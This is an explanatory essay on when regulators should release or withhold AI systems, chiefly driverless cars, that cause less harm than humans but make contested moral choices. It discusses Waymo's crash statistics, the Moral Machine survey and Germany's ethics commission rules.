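# Withholding AI systems that are safer than humans but imperfectly ethical

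## The decision to release or withhold, and its two errors

Some AI systems do dangerous work with less harm than the people they would replace, yet act on moral choices that nobody has settled. Driverless cars are the usual example. Their software determines how much room they leave a cyclist and how much danger passengers bear for the sake of people outside. Carmakers, passengers and pedestrians disagree about both. A government that licenses the cars therefore has to judge whether fewer deaths are reason enough to allow them while the disagreement lasts. It can err by allowing a system it should have kept off the road, or by refusing one it should have allowed.

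Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, faced the disagreement in San Francisco. Its cars there drove very politely until the company changed the software. A Waymo product director told Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, that the company wanted the cars to be "confidently assertive", because passive cars disrupt traffic and it could not otherwise have grown in so busy a city. Marc Schreiber was walking through a crosswalk when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had cleared its front. He preferred the old behaviour. His objection was to how the car shared the street with him, which is compatible with Waymo's (2026) estimate that its cars have spared at least 841 people an injury over 270 million miles.

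Carmakers have struggled even to state a position. In 2016 a Mercedes manager, Christoph von Hugo, told a magazine that the firm's future driverless cars would protect the people inside. Morris (2016), in *Mercedes-Benz's Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders*, took this to include cases where pedestrians would die. Within about a week the parent company, Daimler, said he had been misquoted. Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* printed Daimler's full statement, which said that neither programmers nor machines may weigh the value of human lives, and that German law forbids deciding for one person and against another.

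Daimler's answer does not account for ordinary driving, where any position the software chooses for the car already makes some people slightly safer and others slightly less safe. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, asked 1,807 people in Germany to slide a driverless car left or right to position it between two other road users. The middle position made a collision least likely, and any collision would kill everyone involved. On average, people moved the car from the middle towards the vehicle with fewer passengers, even when they had to imagine themselves riding in the driverless car.

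The public also has no single view that a maker could adopt. In an online survey of 182 Americans, reported in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In a later survey from the same paper, people imagined riding with a relative and rated how likely they were to buy a car that would make this kind of sacrifice. The median answer was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that put its passengers first. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (Mayer, Bell and Buchner, 2021) also found that people's preferred action depends strongly on whether they take the perspective of a passenger, pedestrian or onlooker.

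### The terms of the decision

A *moral specification* is the set of rules, weights or training that determines how a system acts when interests conflict. It can be as simple as a list of numbers. *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Teller and Lombrozo, 2015), a patent that Google obtained in 2015, describes a car stuck behind a truck that blocks its view of a traffic light. The car could move one lane to the left to see better. To decide, the software multiplies the badness of each possible mishap by its probability, adds up the resulting penalties and compares the total with the value of the better view. Hitting a pedestrian has a badness of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, so its penalty is 1. Colliding with the truck has a badness of 5,000 and a probability of 0.01%, so its penalty is 0.5. If the car plans no right turn, all the penalties add up to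 8, against a gain of 30 from seeing the light, so the car pulls out. If the inventors had set the badness of hitting a pedestrian at 3 million, the total would have been 37 and the car would have stayed where it was. These are illustrative figures in an old patent, not the settings of any car now on the road, but they show that someone has to choose how much weight hitting a pedestrian gets.

An instruction to "minimise risk" must still specify whose risk to minimise. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) points out that most planning software measures risk from its own car's position. When a car cuts in ahead of a slower one, its software may measure little risk while the people in the slower car feel they are in considerable danger. A system's moral specification is *unresolved* if, when the time comes to decide on release, people dispute it, it is incomplete,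 or its makers know it is partly wrong.

The *human baseline* is the rate at which the people the system would replace cause harm when doing the same task in the same conditions. Germany's ethics code for automated vehicles includes a comparison of this kind. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan report in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* that the code treats licensing as unjustifiable unless the system promises at least a reduction in harm compared with human driving.

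A *release error* is allowing a system that does more harm or wrong than keeping it back would have done. A *withholding error* is keeping back a system whose release would have done more good than harm. Slotkin (2026) argues in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* that tens of thousands of lives are lost each year because driverless cars are being adopted slowly, which would be close to a withholding error.

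Both definitions compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. A fatal crash therefore does not prove a release error, since human drivers might have killed more people on the same trips. For the same reason, a regulator can reason well from the evidence and still commit either error. The definitions include the word "wrong" because a system might injure fewer people and still treat some of them unjustly.

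### Where the two errors come from

The names for the two errors come from statistics. Statisticians analyzing a drug trial usually start by assuming that the drug does nothing, then ask how surprising the results would be if that were so. They may conclude that a useless drug works (a false positive, or Type I error) or miss a drug that does work (a false negative, or Type II error). For a given number of patients, a stricter standard of proof makes false positives rarer and false negatives more common.

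Writers on drug approval then applied the terms to the regulator's decision instead of the statistical test. Intriligator's *Drug Evaluations* defines a Type I error as approving a drug that is unsafe or ineffective, and a Type II error as failing to approve one that is safe and effective. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts both delay and refusal as Type II errors, and its example of a Type I error is the European approval of thalidomide, which caused birth defects. The numbered labels are easy to swap, and the columnist Williams (2018) reverses them in *FDA Policies Kill*, which is a good reason to prefer plain names.

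The four possible outcomes fit in a small table.

| | Release would do more good than harm or wrong | Release would do more harm or wrong than good |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulator releases** | Correct release: people live who would have died under the human baseline | Release error: the system does damage that keeping it back would have prevented |
| **Regulator withholds** | Withholding error: people die whom the system would have spared | Correct withholding: the damage never happens |

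A version of the grid for drugs appears in *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, a polemic against the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and *The Australian experiment* applies the same grid to surgical and diagnostic procedures. Both add that people hurt by a bad product can be identified, and their injuries prompt a correction, whereas nobody can name the people a missing product would have saved. Much of this literature is partisan. Its writers tend to think that the FDA is too afraid of the visible error, and *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2015) makes the same charge in more measured terms. They may be right about the FDA, but the grid alone cannot establish it, because it doesn't show how often each error occurs or how much harm it does.

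### What counts as withholding

Writers on drug regulation mostly consider refusal and delay. A regulator of AI systems has more ways to withhold them, and California, where the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses driverless vehicles, has used most of these.

Refusal is the simplest way to withhold a system. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the state barred driverless vehicles above about 10,000 pounds until April 2026, and it still bars those that carry hazardous materials. Regulators can also delay release by issuing permits in stages. Under the rules announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test first with a safety driver and then without one before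 it may apply to run a commercial service. Each testing stage requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones.

A regulator can also restrict a system's *operating conditions*, meaning the places, tasks and circumstances in which it may work. On 11 November 2026 the department barred Waymo from freeways after its cars drove into a construction closure and one tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company must prove its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before it can return. As a last resort, a regulator can withdraw a system altogether. The department revoked the permit of Waymo's rival Cruise after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet in an October 2023 collision and the company allegedly misrepresented what had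 happened.

Any of these acts can be a withholding error, and declining to take it can be a release error. People who cannot take a Waymo on the freeway will often travel the same freeway with a human driver, so the ban is a mistake if those drivers do more harm there than Waymo's cars would. Judging the ban therefore requires comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers on freeways, and a good record on city streets is not enough.

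The errors are also smaller when regulators have several options. Before the 2026 rules, the department could only suspend or revoke a permit. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews and one collided with a fire engine in August 2023, officials thought a ban was too drastic and had to negotiate with the company to halve its fleet voluntarily, according to the California State Assembly briefing. The new rules let them impose such a cut.

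A rule about how a system must behave can keep it out of use without a regulator banning it, if the rule puts buyers off. Bonnefon and colleagues asked people how likely they were to buy a driverless car if the government required it to minimise total casualties, even at its passengers' expense. The median answer was 21 out of 100, compared with 59 without the requirement. The researchers warned that such a rule might slow adoption enough to cause more deaths than its better ethics prevented. These were hypothetical purchases in 2015, and in the scenarios the car sacrificed its own passengers. Krügel and Uhl found people far more willing to accept a slightly higher risk for others' benefit, so a real rule about lane position might meet less resistance.

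Companies make the same decision before any regulator does, and with different incentives. *The Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Governance Problem* (2022) treats the question of who decides as the main ethical issue in the field, much more important than puzzles about whom a car should hit. Its example is a founder whose investors will close the company unless a car drives in public with nobody at the wheel by 31 December. The founder guesses that there is a five in six chance of hurting nobody. Waiting would cost the founder a billion dollars, while a stranger would bear the harm if the release went wrong. If the FDA's critics are right, officials have the opposite incentive, which is to withhold.

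### An invented example

All the numbers here are made up. Suppose that human drivers kill 100 people a year on the trips that a driving system would take over, and that the system would kill 40. Release saves 60 lives a year, or 600 over ten years. The system's moral specification is unresolved. Let *q* be the probability that it is seriously wrong, and let *L* be the loss over the ten years if it is, counted in lives so that it can go into the same sum. Permanent refusal leaves everything as it was and scores zero. Release scores 600 − *qL*, so it beats permanent refusal when

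600 > *qL*.

If *L* is 3,000, the threshold is *q* = 0.2. At *q* = 0.1, the expected moral loss is 300, and release is better than withholding by 300 lives. At *q* = 0.3, release is worse by 300 lives.

The table gives the same threshold. If the specification is sound, refusing release is a withholding error that loses 600 lives. If it is seriously wrong, releasing the system is a release error that causes 3,000 deaths and prevents 600, a net loss of 2,400 lives. The release error loses four times as many lives, so the regulator should want better than four-to-one odds that the specification is sound, which means a *q* below 0.2.

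An *L* of 3,000 is far more than the 400 people the system kills over the ten years, so counting its victims cannot justify it. The fault might instead be a *risk shift*, which is a change in who bears the harm, as distinct from a change in the total. If 20 of the 100 people whom human drivers kill each year are pedestrians, and 30 of the system's 40 annual victims would be, then over the decade 600 fewer people die but 100 more pedestrians do. A regulator who thought this so unjust that they added a penalty of ten lives for each extra pedestrian death would set *L* at 1,000, and would still release the system at any *q* below 0.6. If *L* is under 600, releasing the system is always the better choice. Someone with a threshold of 0.2 either takes a very grave view of the fault or sees a wrong in it that has little to do with deaths.

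The calculation also rests on three doubtful assumptions. The first is that the safety gain is known, but the figure of 60 lives a year is a forecast. If the true gain were 20 lives a year, the threshold would fall from 0.2 to about 0.07.

It also assumes that moral loss can be counted in lives. Someone who agrees with Daimler that programmers may not weigh one life against another may well refuse to give *L* any value, and then no estimate of *q* will help.

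It also allows only immediate release or permanent refusal. On these figures, delaying release by a year loses 60 lives, compared with 600 for permanent refusal, and the makers could use the year to work on the specification. Release need not be permanent either. If the moral loss built up evenly, at 300 a year, and a regulator found the fault and withdrew the system after a year, the error would be 240 lives instead of 2,400.

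## What it takes to show that a system is safer than humans

The invented example assumed a saving of 60 lives a year. With a real system, a regulator first has to establish the saving by comparing the system's record with that of human drivers. How reliable the comparison is depends on which drivers it uses and how much driving it covers.

### Which human driver

The usual comparison is with the average of everyone who drives on the same roads, including people who are drunk, tired or texting. Waymo uses this average because it wants to measure how its cars change the roads as they are. The average driver is close to, but not exactly, the driver a Waymo actually replaces, since a passenger might otherwise have hired a human taxi driver, who is probably sober. Waymo knows of no public data on crash rates for taxi and ride-hailing drivers across the outcomes it reports.

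A sober and attentive driver would be harder to beat. Waymo tests how well its software avoids collisions by comparing it with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the hazard. It has no real crash rate for such a driver, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

In Britain, section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which is not yet in force, requires ministers to draw up safety principles with two aims. Automated vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and Britain's roads should be safer with them than without them. The government's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that "careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human drivers. The Department for Transport published draft principles in a consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), and the insurance brokers'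 association BIBA (2026) expects the final version to reach Parliament in 2027.

The department considers a careful and competent driver better than average but has not said by how much. It rejected a numerical target because British trials will be too small to test one for some years, and because collision figures are available only after a vehicle is on the road. Assessors would instead look at behaviour, such as whether the car anticipates hazards and adapts to the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority describes the careful and competent driver more concretely, as someone good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

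Whether a system that is only modestly safer than the average driver counts as safer than humans can depend on which drivers it is compared with. Alcohol played a part in 30% of American traffic deaths in 2024, according to *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, from the non-profit National Safety Council. If, for illustration, drunk drivers account for all of those deaths and 1% of the miles driven, the death rate for everyone else is about 29% lower than the average. A system that kills 15% fewer people per mile than the average driver would then kill about 20% more than a sober driver.

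Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) complains in its headline that the average human driver is too easy to beat. That is a fair complaint about how good a car ought to be, but the average is the right comparison for judging whether releasing the car will save lives, because the cars replace drunk and distracted drivers too. A car that is safer than the average driver but less safe than a careful one could still reduce deaths, and refusing it could be a withholding error. The department argues against any standard higher than "careful and competent" because it would delay the benefits. The same argument counts, to some degree, against setting the standard above the average.

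### Waymo's own figures

Waymo has the largest record, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human at the wheel by the end of June 2026. It reports 0.67 crashes causing any injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Crashes causing serious injury or death were 95% rarer, with only three where human drivers would have had about 58.

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that federal rules require it to file, regardless of who was at fault. The human rate comes from police records and mileage estimates for the same counties, excluding freeways. About 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo scales up the human count to include them. It also weights the human rate toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's reduction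 would be 74%.

Waymo conducted and funded this analysis itself. Its researchers have published the methods in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data. The comparison leaves out freeways, does not adjust for time of day, and excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, even if the car helped to cause them. Waymo needs the police report to classify a crash as serious, and it marks the case "unknown" if the report has not arrived. Because the total is only three, a few unknown cases could change it a good deal.

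### The insurance institute's study

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used a different method and found a smaller advantage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, paid for the study. The main difficulty was that driverless-car companies had to report minor collisions that an ordinary driver would never report to the police.

The researchers began with 1,692 federal reports filed between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed duplicates, incidents off public roads and events that were not crashes, which left 736. They read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known brand. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, which had covered about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes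 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

The sorting is subjective, though counting every "maybe" as a "yes" biases the comparison against Waymo. The overall human rate also depends on where people drove, and Waymo drove mostly in Phoenix and San Francisco. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there makes little difference. It lowers the human rate from 4.06 to about 3.8 and the reduction to 67%.

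The results for individual cities vary much more. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles. With one crash instead of two, the rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate. Two crashes in that distance are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles, so they are no evidence that the cars drive worse in Austin. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles there, with 84% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark.

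The San Francisco result is harder to dismiss, but it depends on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. An earlier IIHS study, described in *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes*, estimated that seeing better and never being incapacitated would prevent only about a third of crashes. If that national share held in San Francisco, the human rate of 2.40 crashes per million miles would fall to 1.60 for a driver who saw everything and never got drunk or fell asleep, about the same as Waymo's 1.56.

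However, the human crash rate for San Francisco is uncertain. Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71, more than five times as high. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, Waymo's figure is less than one and a half times Teoh and colleagues', which is roughly the difference that adjusting for unreported crashes would produce. Much of the remaining gap in San Francisco is probably because Teoh and colleagues' figure covers the wider urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo's is weighted towards the streets its cars use. Streetsblog USA suggests that inconsistent police reporting may also contribute. Even on Teoh and colleagues' figures, Waymo had 76% fewer injury crashes per mile in San Francisco, although that result is based on five crashes.

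The study is not fully independent of Waymo. Its mileage figures come from the company, because no federal rule requires companies to publish them, and two of the researchers had previously worked with Waymo staff to write a checklist for this kind of study. Since other companies publish little or no mileage, the result applies only to Waymo. It also excludes freeway driving and all driving after 2024.

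The study includes only three crashes involving cyclists, so the rate could be anywhere from 62% lower than the human one to nearly four times as high. Waymo's longer record includes nine crashes that injured a cyclist, where the human benchmark predicts 65, and seven that injured a pedestrian, where it predicts 93. These figures show no sign that risk has shifted from passengers to people outside the car.

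Nearly half of the 64 Waymos were empty when they crashed. An empty car has nobody inside to injure, which lowers the injury rate even if the car drives no better. Waymo has a good reply, which is that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes that set off an airbag have also fallen by 82%. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, drew the suitably narrow conclusion that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

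### How many miles it takes to show fewer deaths

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so even a record with no deaths proves little until the system has driven many miles. Suppose a system has a probability *p* of a fatal crash in each mile. Its chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. If that chance is below 5%, driving *n* miles without a fatal crash rules out that value of *p* with 95% confidence. Setting e^(−*pn*) equal to 0.05 gives *pn* ≈ 2.996. The highest rate compatible with no fatal crashes in *n* miles is therefore about 3/*n*, which is known as the *rule of three*.

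Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND made this calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). At the time, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show that they were no deadlier than human drivers, the cars would have to go about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would have needed twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

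The death rate has since fallen, which makes parity harder to show. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026), from the federal road safety agency, estimates 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026, which raises the requirement to 294 million miles. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) gives a full-year rate of 1.10 for 2025, which requires 272 million miles. The NSC estimate of 1.12 for early 2026 requires 267 million. Even with no deaths, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would meet only the last of these requirements.

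All of this assumes a record without deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes up to the end of 2024. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because it thinks its mileage is still too low for a statistically significant result. By June 2026 it had had three crashes with a serious injury or worse, so at most three were fatal, unless some of the "unknown" cases were too. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that in August a car in Dallas hit a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane and died. A fair comparison has to include such crashes even if the Waymo did nothing wrong, because the human figures include them.

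The national death rate is also a poor measure for a single fleet. When two cars collide and one person dies, the national rate divides that death by the miles of both cars, but a fleet that owns one of the cars would count the whole death against its own miles alone. Counting vehicles involved in fatal crashes makes more sense. In the places and years that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers had 4,895 such involvements in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. The table gives the miles needed to show parity on each measure.

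| Fatal crashes so far | Against 1.02 national deaths per 100 million miles | Against 2.2 local involvements per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 294 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 465 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 617 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 760 million | 352 million |

Against the local benchmark, Waymo's 271 million miles show parity with human drivers on deaths if its cars had been in no more than one fatal crash by June 2026, but not if they had been in two.

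For this reason, the case for driverless cars relies mainly on injuries as a *surrogate measure*, an early or indirect measure that stands in for the outcome that matters. This is reasonable because a car that avoids most injury crashes probably avoids many fatal ones. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with its software replacing one of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But people had caused these crashes, so simulating them cannot reveal a crash that only software would cause.

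### Objections to the record

Waymo's miles come from many versions of its software, while a regulator has to decide about the next one. If the count restarted after every update, no version would ever drive enough miles to pass. Waymo says that researchers routinely pool different versions of safety technology, such as automatic braking, and that it tests each release before using it. The results so far support pooling. *Automated vehicles* cites research that found serious crashes were 85% below the human rate after 56.7 million miles. With nearly five times the mileage, and after the switch to more assertive driving in San Francisco, the reduction is 95%. A bad update could still raise the crash rate, so a regulator should look at the latest miles separately as well as the total.

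Companies also choose where their cars drive. Waymo's main cities get very little snow. In the institute's study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. A comparison with local drivers removes some of this advantage, but Teoh and colleagues had no data on mileage by speed limit, so they could not fully correct for it. The record is good evidence about the streets where the cars have driven, but not about freeways or snowy cities.

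Human staff help the cars remotely when the cars meet something confusing. A regulator allows the whole service, staff included, so some critics' conclusion that the cars aren't really driving themselves matters little for safety. But the service's safety record is a guide to its future safety only if the number of staff keeps up with the number of cars. Outsiders would struggle to check this from federal crash reports, which, as Teoh and colleagues note, do not separate staff who steer a car from staff who only advise it.

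Another worry is that cheap rides will lead to more driving. All of the results are rates per mile, so they don't account for the crashes that extra miles would add. On Waymo's figures, however, injury crashes would rise only if more than five driverless miles replaced each human mile.

The most serious objection is that a low average can hide new kinds of failure. The mix of crashes has already changed. Waymo has 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than human drivers would, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes make up about half of its injury crashes, compared with a sixth of the human total. In the institute's smaller sample, the Waymo was usually the car in front.

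That change is harmless enough if every type of crash becomes rarer. A fault that appears only in unusual situations is more worrying, because every car in the fleet may share it and it will barely change the average. Waymo points out that its totals include every kind of crash, even those in which someone hits a Waymo that has stopped unexpectedly, but they can't include crashes that haven't happened yet. If a fleet had passed 1,000 emergency scenes without hurting anyone, by the rule of three it might still hurt someone at up to three in every thousand. A regulator therefore needs evidence about rare situations in particular, which ordinary driving will be slow to supply.

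### Agreement with experts

The evidence on driverless cars consists of data on crashes. Developers of medical AI often report less direct evidence of safety, which is how often their system makes the same choice as a doctor. The company behind Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals has done this. A high rate of agreement cannot show that a system is safer than doctors.

How often a system agrees with humans doesn't show whether it is safer than they are. Suppose that doctors make a harmful mistake in 20 of every 1,000 prescriptions, and that a system makes the same choice as they do in 990. The system makes 10 harmful mistakes if the doctors were wrong and it was right in all ten remaining cases, but 30 if the doctors were right and its choices were harmful. With the same 99% agreement, it could therefore halve the number of harmful mistakes or increase it by half. A system that agreed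 with the doctors every time would repeat all 20 of their mistakes, so it would be only as safe as they are.

The sample is often too small as well. If a system made no harmful choice in 500 test cases, its true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 6,000 in every million prescriptions. Test cases also tend to leave out complications, such as patients forgetting which other drugs they take. Showing that the system is safer would require comparing how often patients have a bad drug reaction after the system renews their prescription with how often similar patients have one after a doctor does.

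## What it means for a system to be imperfectly ethical

If a driverless car hits a cyclist because its camera missed her, that is an ordinary safety failure, and a better camera would prevent it. A better camera wouldn't help if the car saw her but passed close to her because its makers gave more weight to the passengers' time. Ordinary safety failures go away once a system carries out its moral specification without mistakes, but moral faults can remain.

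A system can have four kinds of moral fault, sometimes several at once. People may disagree about what the system should do. They may agree, but its rules or training may reflect their view poorly. The system may shift risk onto one group even as it reduces the total. Or it may make the same contestable choice everywhere, where human drivers would have made different ones. These faults differ in how much harm they can do and in whether delaying the system's release would help fix them.

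### When people disagree

The largest attempt to measure moral disagreement about driverless cars is the Moral Machine, a website that a team based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In each dilemma, a car could not avoid killing one of two groups, and the visitor clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each group had one to five characters, chosen from 20 that included a girl, an executive, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog. Each session had 13 dilemmas, nearly all of them drawn from about 26 million possible ones.

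The dilemmas varied nine factors: the characters' species (human or pet), number, age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were crossing legally, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve. For each factor, the researchers calculated how much it changed a character's chance of being spared, averaging over the others. Young characters' chance was 0.49 higher than old characters', which means that in a direct choice between the two, the young would be spared about three times in four.

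The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers was weak, although this choice has given carmakers the most trouble. A weak average could mean that most people don't care, or that people with firm views split almost evenly. Nearly half a million visitors also gave their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion, and none of these factors reversed any of the nine preferences.

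Countries differed more. The 130 countries with at least 100 respondents fell into three clusters, which the researchers called Western, Eastern and Southern. The Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. The Southern cluster, mainly Latin America and countries with French influence, had an unusually strong preference for sparing women and fit people. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) gives scores for four countries on a scale from 0, the weakest national preference, to 1, the strongest. On sparing the larger group, the United States scores 0.68, Mexico 0.53, China 0.21 and Japan 0. On sparing the young, Mexico scores 0.68, the United States 0.63, Japan 0.28 and China 0.10.

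Japan's score of zero means that its preference for saving more people was the weakest of any country on the scale, not that Japanese visitors were indifferent. Countries mostly disagree about how much weight to give each consideration. This disagreement still matters because the weights determine what to do when considerations conflict, as when a car must hit either one child or two pensioners.

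### What a survey can settle

Critics object first that such choices hardly ever arise. In the roundtable *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues (2021) agreed that the experiment directs attention to the wrong problem. Kuipers, a computer scientist, pointed out that driving instructors teach learners to slow down on a narrow street where something might suddenly block the way, so a good driver avoids the dilemma several seconds before it would occur. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, by an expert group that advised the European Commission, also calls dilemmas rare and says they are not the most urgent ethical issue.

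Awad and colleagues reply that people need to agree on a rule for these dilemmas, however rare they are. They add that nobody knows how rare they are, since drivers who die can't report a dilemma and survivors may not have noticed one. These are fair reasons to have a rule, but weak reasons to delay a system until everyone agrees on one.

The Moral Machine also removed all uncertainty about who the characters were and who would die under each choice. Lundgren (2020), in *Safety requirements vs. crashing ethically*, argues that preferences about deaths that are certain do not convert reliably into preferences about risks, because people's attitudes to risk do not follow the standard models. Someone who would save two strangers over one may still refuse to let a car raise one person's risk slightly to lower two other people's. Koopman, a safety engineer, warned that if cars identified hospital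 staff by their scrubs and protected them, other pedestrians would start wearing scrubs.

A deeper objection is that a poll cannot show what is right. Lundgren argues that if a majority had racist preferences, carmakers should not be guided by them. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that preferences are facts about people, and that any method of adding them up probably commits the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of inferring what ought to be from what is. In the experiment itself, for example, visitors from more unequal countries were more inclined to spare people of high status, and few people would want cars programmed to do the same.

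Awad and colleagues concede much of this, acknowledging that their visitors were self-selected and may not represent their countries. They warn policymakers not to treat the data as the final word, but still think public opinion matters because people who reject the ethics of driverless cars will not buy them. Lundgren doubts that too, and cites a 2014 survey showing that people also disagree about who should make the ethical choices. It asked who should decide how a car responds when it must kill either its passenger or a child, and 44% said the passenger, 33% said lawmakers and 12% said the manufacturer.

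The critics are right that nobody should program a car from these results. But people disagree about ordinary driving as well as dilemmas, as they did when Krügel and Uhl asked them where in the lane a car should drive.

### A rule for release while disagreement lasts

Germany's transport ministry (BMVI) faced this problem in 2016. It appointed a commission of 14 people under a former constitutional judge. Its members included a bishop, philosophers, lawyers, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The commission's 20 rules, in BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), state when a government may license the cars even though the dilemmas remain unresolved.

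The main condition is the comparison with human driving described earlier, which the commission calls a "positive balance of risks". If the balance is clearly positive, the commission does not consider risks that technology cannot yet remove a reason to keep the cars off the road. It adds that introducing the cars may be an ethical duty if they would prevent enough damage.

The commission concludes that no standard for resolving genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one life and another, can be beyond ethical question. A court can judge a driver's actions in an emergency afterwards, and may excuse one who unlawfully killed one person to save several, but a programmer has to decide in advance, without knowing the people or circumstances involved. The rules therefore ask makers to design cars that avoid dilemmas by driving defensively and operating only in manageable conditions.

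If a crash is unavoidable, the software must not distinguish between people by age, sex or physical or mental condition. It must not offset victims against each other, though "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". The commission reconciles these two statements by considering the time when the programmer writes the software, before anyone knows who will be in the crash. At that point, a rule that lowers everyone's risk equally is in the interest even of the person it later kills, much as a vaccination programme is in the interest of the few people it harms. But the commission rejects sacrificing an identified person to save others. It could not agree on what a car should do if several people are already in danger and the car can save only some of them.

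The body agreed on a test for release even though it failed to agree on the hardest cases. Its ban on distinguishing by age contradicts one of the strongest preferences found in the Moral Machine experiment, and Awad and colleagues predict a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children. That backlash would be a political problem, but it would not show that the ban is mistaken.

The European Union later put similar principles into binding law. Its technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles, in the text on EUR-Lex, forbid any weighting of people by personal characteristics when a risk to life is unavoidable. They also forbid giving the protection of people outside the vehicle lower priority than the protection of those inside. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026.

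### An agreed aim, badly captured

Sometimes people agree on an aim but struggle to write a rule that captures it. The German commission wanted cars to protect people, so it told makers to accept damage to property if that prevents injury. It also gave counterexamples. A car that swerves into a road tanker to spare a pedestrian might cause an oil spill, and other property damage might cut power to a whole region, which could hurt many more people. The commission kept the rule because it works in most cases and current technology can follow it. A car that hit the tanker would be following its specification exactly, so this is not an ordinary safety failure.

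Language models learn how to behave mostly from training, so their makers may not know what the models have learned. One way to find out is to test how the models reason. MoReBench, a benchmark from 2025, consists of moral dilemmas for which philosophers wrote checklists of points that a good analysis should cover. Strong models' answers covered only about 60% to 75% of these points. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, suspected that the test was at fault, so they asked models to write the checklists themselves. On 100 dilemmas, the lists from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points.

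They then had one model find and rewrite checklist items that were too narrow by the benchmark's own instructions, and a second model review the changes. The rewrite changed 44% of the items. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

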